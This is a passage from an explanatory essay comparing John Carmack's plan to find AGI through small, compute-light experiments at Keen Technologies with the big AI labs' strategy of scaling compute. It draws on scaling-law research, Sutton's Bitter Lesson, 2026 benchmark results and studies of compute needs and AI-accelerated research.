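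Keen's Atari program relies on a replay buffer and a variant of Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting parameters. In his 2025 slides, Carmack describes Adam as "still very hard to beat." By contrast, Oak Lab's website, according to Cole, describes algorithms that save compute and energy by learning without storing or replaying data. Carmack seems more willing than Oak Lab to build on existing tools, although Sutton and Javed also co-authored the Atari paper.

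Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any system operating in it. They argue that no amount of earlier training can therefore cover everything, so the system has to keep adjusting.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines a design that Sutton proposed before leaving Keen. Every part of the system would learn continually, and each parameter would have its own learned step size, which sets how far it moves in response to an error. Parameters that support an old skill could then change slowly while others adapted quickly, which might solve the problem of learning games in sequence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by one of Keen's original investors, Sutton says that networks' tendency to forget is "totally curable." Oak Lab is too early in its work to have shown this in a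 large system.

The 20-watt agent that Oak Lab hopes to build would have a trillion parameters, one for every 100 synapses in the brain. They would fit on 25 of the data-centre GPUs of 2022, compared with 2,500 for a network the size of the brain. Those 25 GPUs could draw about 10,000 watts, 500 times Oak Lab's target, so the company would need far more efficient chips or a program that uses very few of its parameters at a time. But renting the 25 GPUs would cost only about $30 an hour at the early 2023 price. If a trillion parameters proved to be enough for AGI, a small firm could afford the hardware even if Oak Lab never came close to 20 watts.

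## How his view differs from that of laboratories that scale compute

Carmack and the largest AI laboratories disagree mainly about what to do first. He wants to find the missing insights through small experiments before paying for scale. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also look for new ideas, but they keep increasing their computing budgets in the meantime because extra compute has reliably improved their models for years.

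### Why laboratories expect more compute to help

The laboratories' confidence rests on scaling laws, formulas that predict how far a model's error will fall as developers add compute. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its error has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the part above the floor shrinks by about the same proportion each time compute grows tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in measurements of small modern models, the error above the floor was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the error above the floor, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. The returns are poor, but a laboratory can predict them before it pays for a large model. The formula covers only average error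 on text, so it can't predict whether a model will keep learning or take an interest in anything.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws in 2020. They advised developers to use extra compute mostly for larger models and less for more training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and training text equally. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested. Anyone who plans, as Carmack does, to settle the important questions on small systems first risks a similar mistake.

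Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for more compute in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more brings continuous and predictable gains. By that rule, a company must increase its spending exponentially to keep raising intelligence at a steady rate.

Laboratories have also changed what they scale. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 systems, and 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training and more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's 2026 model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." Carmack also works on reinforcement learning, so the two sides have more in common than they did in 2022. But laboratories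 train on many tasks in parallel and then largely fix the parameters before customers use the model. Carmack wants an agent that learns from a single stream of experience, and he calls parallel environments "a crutch" in his 2025 slides for Keen Technologies.

Some hardware researchers doubt that scale will be enough. In a January 2026 talk at Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy calculated that demand for compute was growing fourfold a year, about twice as fast as GPUs were improving. He concluded in his slides, Hennessy (2026), *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, that simply scaling existing models is "unlikely to achieve AGI." He agrees with Carmack that new ideas are needed, but he called for new chip designs and better manufacturing as well as new algorithms and models.

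### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, who worked with Carmack at Keen until July 2026, wrote the best-known argument for relying on compute. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* reviews 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge into programs and made progress for a while, but more general programs that could use faster computers then outperformed theirs. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the methods worth pursuing, because both keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

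Much of this fits Carmack's view. He expects AGI to be a short program that learns nearly everything it knows. In 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that companies had thousands of programmers adding abilities to assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and that most of the code connecting those abilities would be thrown away. He also said that treating thought as the manipulation of symbols had misdirected AI research for decades.

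The essay is harder to reconcile with his order of work. If good methods can go unrecognised until computers are fast enough, whoever owns the most chips will be the first to see the right method work. Carmack could answer that compute helped only once researchers had a general method to run on it, and that today's laboratories may be scaling the wrong method. Large language models are also a doubtful example of Sutton's lesson because, although they use enormous amounts of compute, they learn mostly from text that people wrote, which is another way of supplying human knowledge.

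### Groupthink and off-ramps

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that Altman invited him to a conference and, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, tried to recruit him to OpenAI there. Carmack was flattered but chose to work independently because of what he called "groupthink" among the major players. His example was that OpenAI, Google and Facebook released similar image generation systems within a couple of months of one another in 2022. He said this happened because they all hire from the same pool of academic researchers.

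The example supports his complaint, but it also shows how quickly a good idea spreads. If Keen found one of the missing insights and published it, the large laboratories could probably copy it within months and run it on far more hardware.

Carmack also worries about "off-ramps," products that make money before anyone reaches AGI and distract from the search for it. He turned one down when Brendan Iribe, a former partner at Oculus, asked him to start a company making game content with AI. Carmack thought the company was almost guaranteed to be worth a billion dollars, but he put the value of AGI in the trillions. So far off-ramps have done less harm than he feared, at least at OpenAI, which sells products to a mass market and still built some of the most general systems of 2026.

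Carmack called his competitors' approach "not a bad bet" for companies content with narrow AI, which he expects to change the world, and said it would be "incredibly hubristic" to claim he would get to AGI before them. He sees the research at Keen as one random test point among many and said of it, "It might pan out, it probably won't." Even so, if AGI is worth $1 trillion and he has a 2 per cent chance of getting there, the expected value is $20 billion, a thousand times what Keen raised. Sutton was similarly frank when he joined Carmack in 2023. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* quotes him calling it "truly audacious" for a small team to think it could contribute when other companies had thousands of technical staff and were spending billions.

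Carmack's most substantial criticism is of how language models learn. The Keen slides say that these models "can know everything without learning anything," and that a system should learn from experience instead of "an IID blender." In IID (independent and identically distributed) training, developers shuffle the text so that batches resemble one another, whereas an animal experiences events in order and its actions affect what happens next.

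The way language models have improved gives some support to the criticism. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that it isn't clear models have become much better at learning from few examples, and that developers have mostly widened and improved the data. In a later article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and a co-author compared the gains from changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with the gains from replacing a 2019 collection of web pages with a 2025 one. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. If so, laboratories have made their models far more knowledgeable without much improving how they learn, which is close to Carmack's complaint, though the difference may not matter to a customer who wants a report written.

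### The 2026 results and his two tests

Carmack expected a toddler-like learner to come first and the universal remote worker to develop from it. The laboratories seem to be trying to build the worker directly.

The evaluation group METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this measure in November 2026. On METR's original plot, the length doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gains are clearest in work with checkable answers, such as coding, so the result is relevant to whether AI can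 do a remote worker's job but hardly to whether it shows signs of life. It counts against the idea that a machine must learn as a child does before it can do an adult's job at a computer.

But a worker also has to decide what is worth doing, and there is no formula for scoring that judgement, just as there is none for scoring a contribution to Carmack's strategy meeting. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

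ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the signs-of-life test. Players are given unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

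GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In a run with that setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Carmack wants a system that starts a new game sensibly, and Astra does so on these games. But it learns by keeping notes on the rules it has worked out, and its parameters don't change, so this isn't yet the lifelong learning he has in mind. The games also wait for the player to move, and their rules are fixed and involve no chance. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

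The difference between the setups is good evidence for Carmack's view that ideas can be worth more than compute. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the same level of reasoning effort, the standard run cost $40,705 and scored 54.8 per cent, while the adapted run cost $18,817 and scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that the same two changes tripled an earlier model's score. Memory is one of the abilities Carmack listed as missing in 2022, and here a modest improvement in it more than halved the cost. That improvement would have done nothing for a model that had not already had very expensive training.

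Even the best models answer some easy questions unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent.

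A remote worker who has to get 20 such judgements right in a row, with a 97 per cent chance on each, will succeed only about 54 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. Ordinary work probably produces fewer errors, because the researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Using more compute when answering therefore does little to fix these errors, though the result doesn't show whether more training would. In 2023 Carmack said that deep learning could already do everything a two-year-old can do in perception. The mug question doesn't refute him, since few two-year-olds could answer it, but it does suggest that deep learning's perception is less complete than he thought.

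### Running a model and training one

DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, took far more hardware to train than it takes to run. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the parameters fit on nine GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes a few more GPUs for working memory. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 GPUs for about two months.

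A university department could therefore run the model, but it was trained on a cluster about as large as Carmack expects a human-level system to need just to run.

DeepSeek-V3's training run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times what a brain performs in 30 years on Carlsmith's central estimate, yet the model does not come close to passing either of Carmack's tests. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, present methods waste most of the compute they use, as Carmack believes. If it is much too low, the comparison shows only that the training run was too small.

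### Whether ideas and compute can be separated

Carmack's plan assumes that a small laboratory can find important ideas before it can afford to use them at full scale. The history of language models partly tests this assumption. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and works out from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, data-centre GPUs from 2022.

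The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is the most important item on the list, and it required little computation. Its experiments, including the comparisons, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight older GPUs. An RTX 4090 running at full speed could repeat them all in about five days.

These figures somewhat overstate what small laboratories can do. Barnett counted published experiments but left out failures and the later work of testing each idea at scale. The requirements are also rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year in operations among innovations that used a significant amount of compute. If that trend continues, a typical one would take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, which would cost more than $1 million at early 2023 rental prices even if the GPUs were never idle. Keen could pay for a few such projects but not for dozens of failed ones.

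An idea can also take little compute to develop but need a large computer to be of much benefit. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than ten times more efficient at that size.

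They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and about a twenty-ninth to reach the stronger. The advantage grows to about 350 times if extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023. They estimate that the move to Transformers and the 2022 correction to the scaling laws account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that developers with the most compute have benefited most from new algorithms, and that a researcher with little compute could easily overlook a great algorithm.

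Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives the smaller example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. The technique looked unimpressive in 2019 because researchers tried it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It became valuable once models grew.

This is a serious problem for Keen, but probably less serious than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's growing advantage by testing each design at several sizes and comparing how fast the error fell. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, not many more than Keen's Atari network. A small laboratory can do the same if it tests each idea at more than one size. The extrapolation to 2023 covers a very wide range, though, and is sensitive to small errors in the measured slope. Eight H100s could also reach the 2023 budget, about 10²² operations, in a month or two. Carmack now regrets avoiding larger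 experiments for so long, and these findings suggest he is right to.

Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and GPUs between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when an organisation can readily replace one input with the other and 0 when it can't replace either. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but roughly 0 when they counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models.

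The data don't show which of these answers is right, because there were only 27 observations and the calculation assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The second answer is less worrying for Keen than for a company that builds language models. The largest programs in Keen's part of the field still run on a handful of GPUs, so Keen can afford a full-size experiment. That would change if Carmack got small systems to work and wanted to know whether they grow into something like a toddler.

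The laboratories also have reason to keep buying compute because they increasingly expect AI models to find the next ideas. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

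Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed through extra research labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress. He still thinks compute could become a limit later, especially if many of the best algorithms show their benefits only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff, each one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and rising.

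Carmack's plan depends on people coming up with the missing insights, and he made it before models could do much research. If models can now produce some of the ideas, a laboratory with more compute can run more of them, an advantage he did not account for. Keen can get some of the same help by renting public models, which are also getting better at programming.
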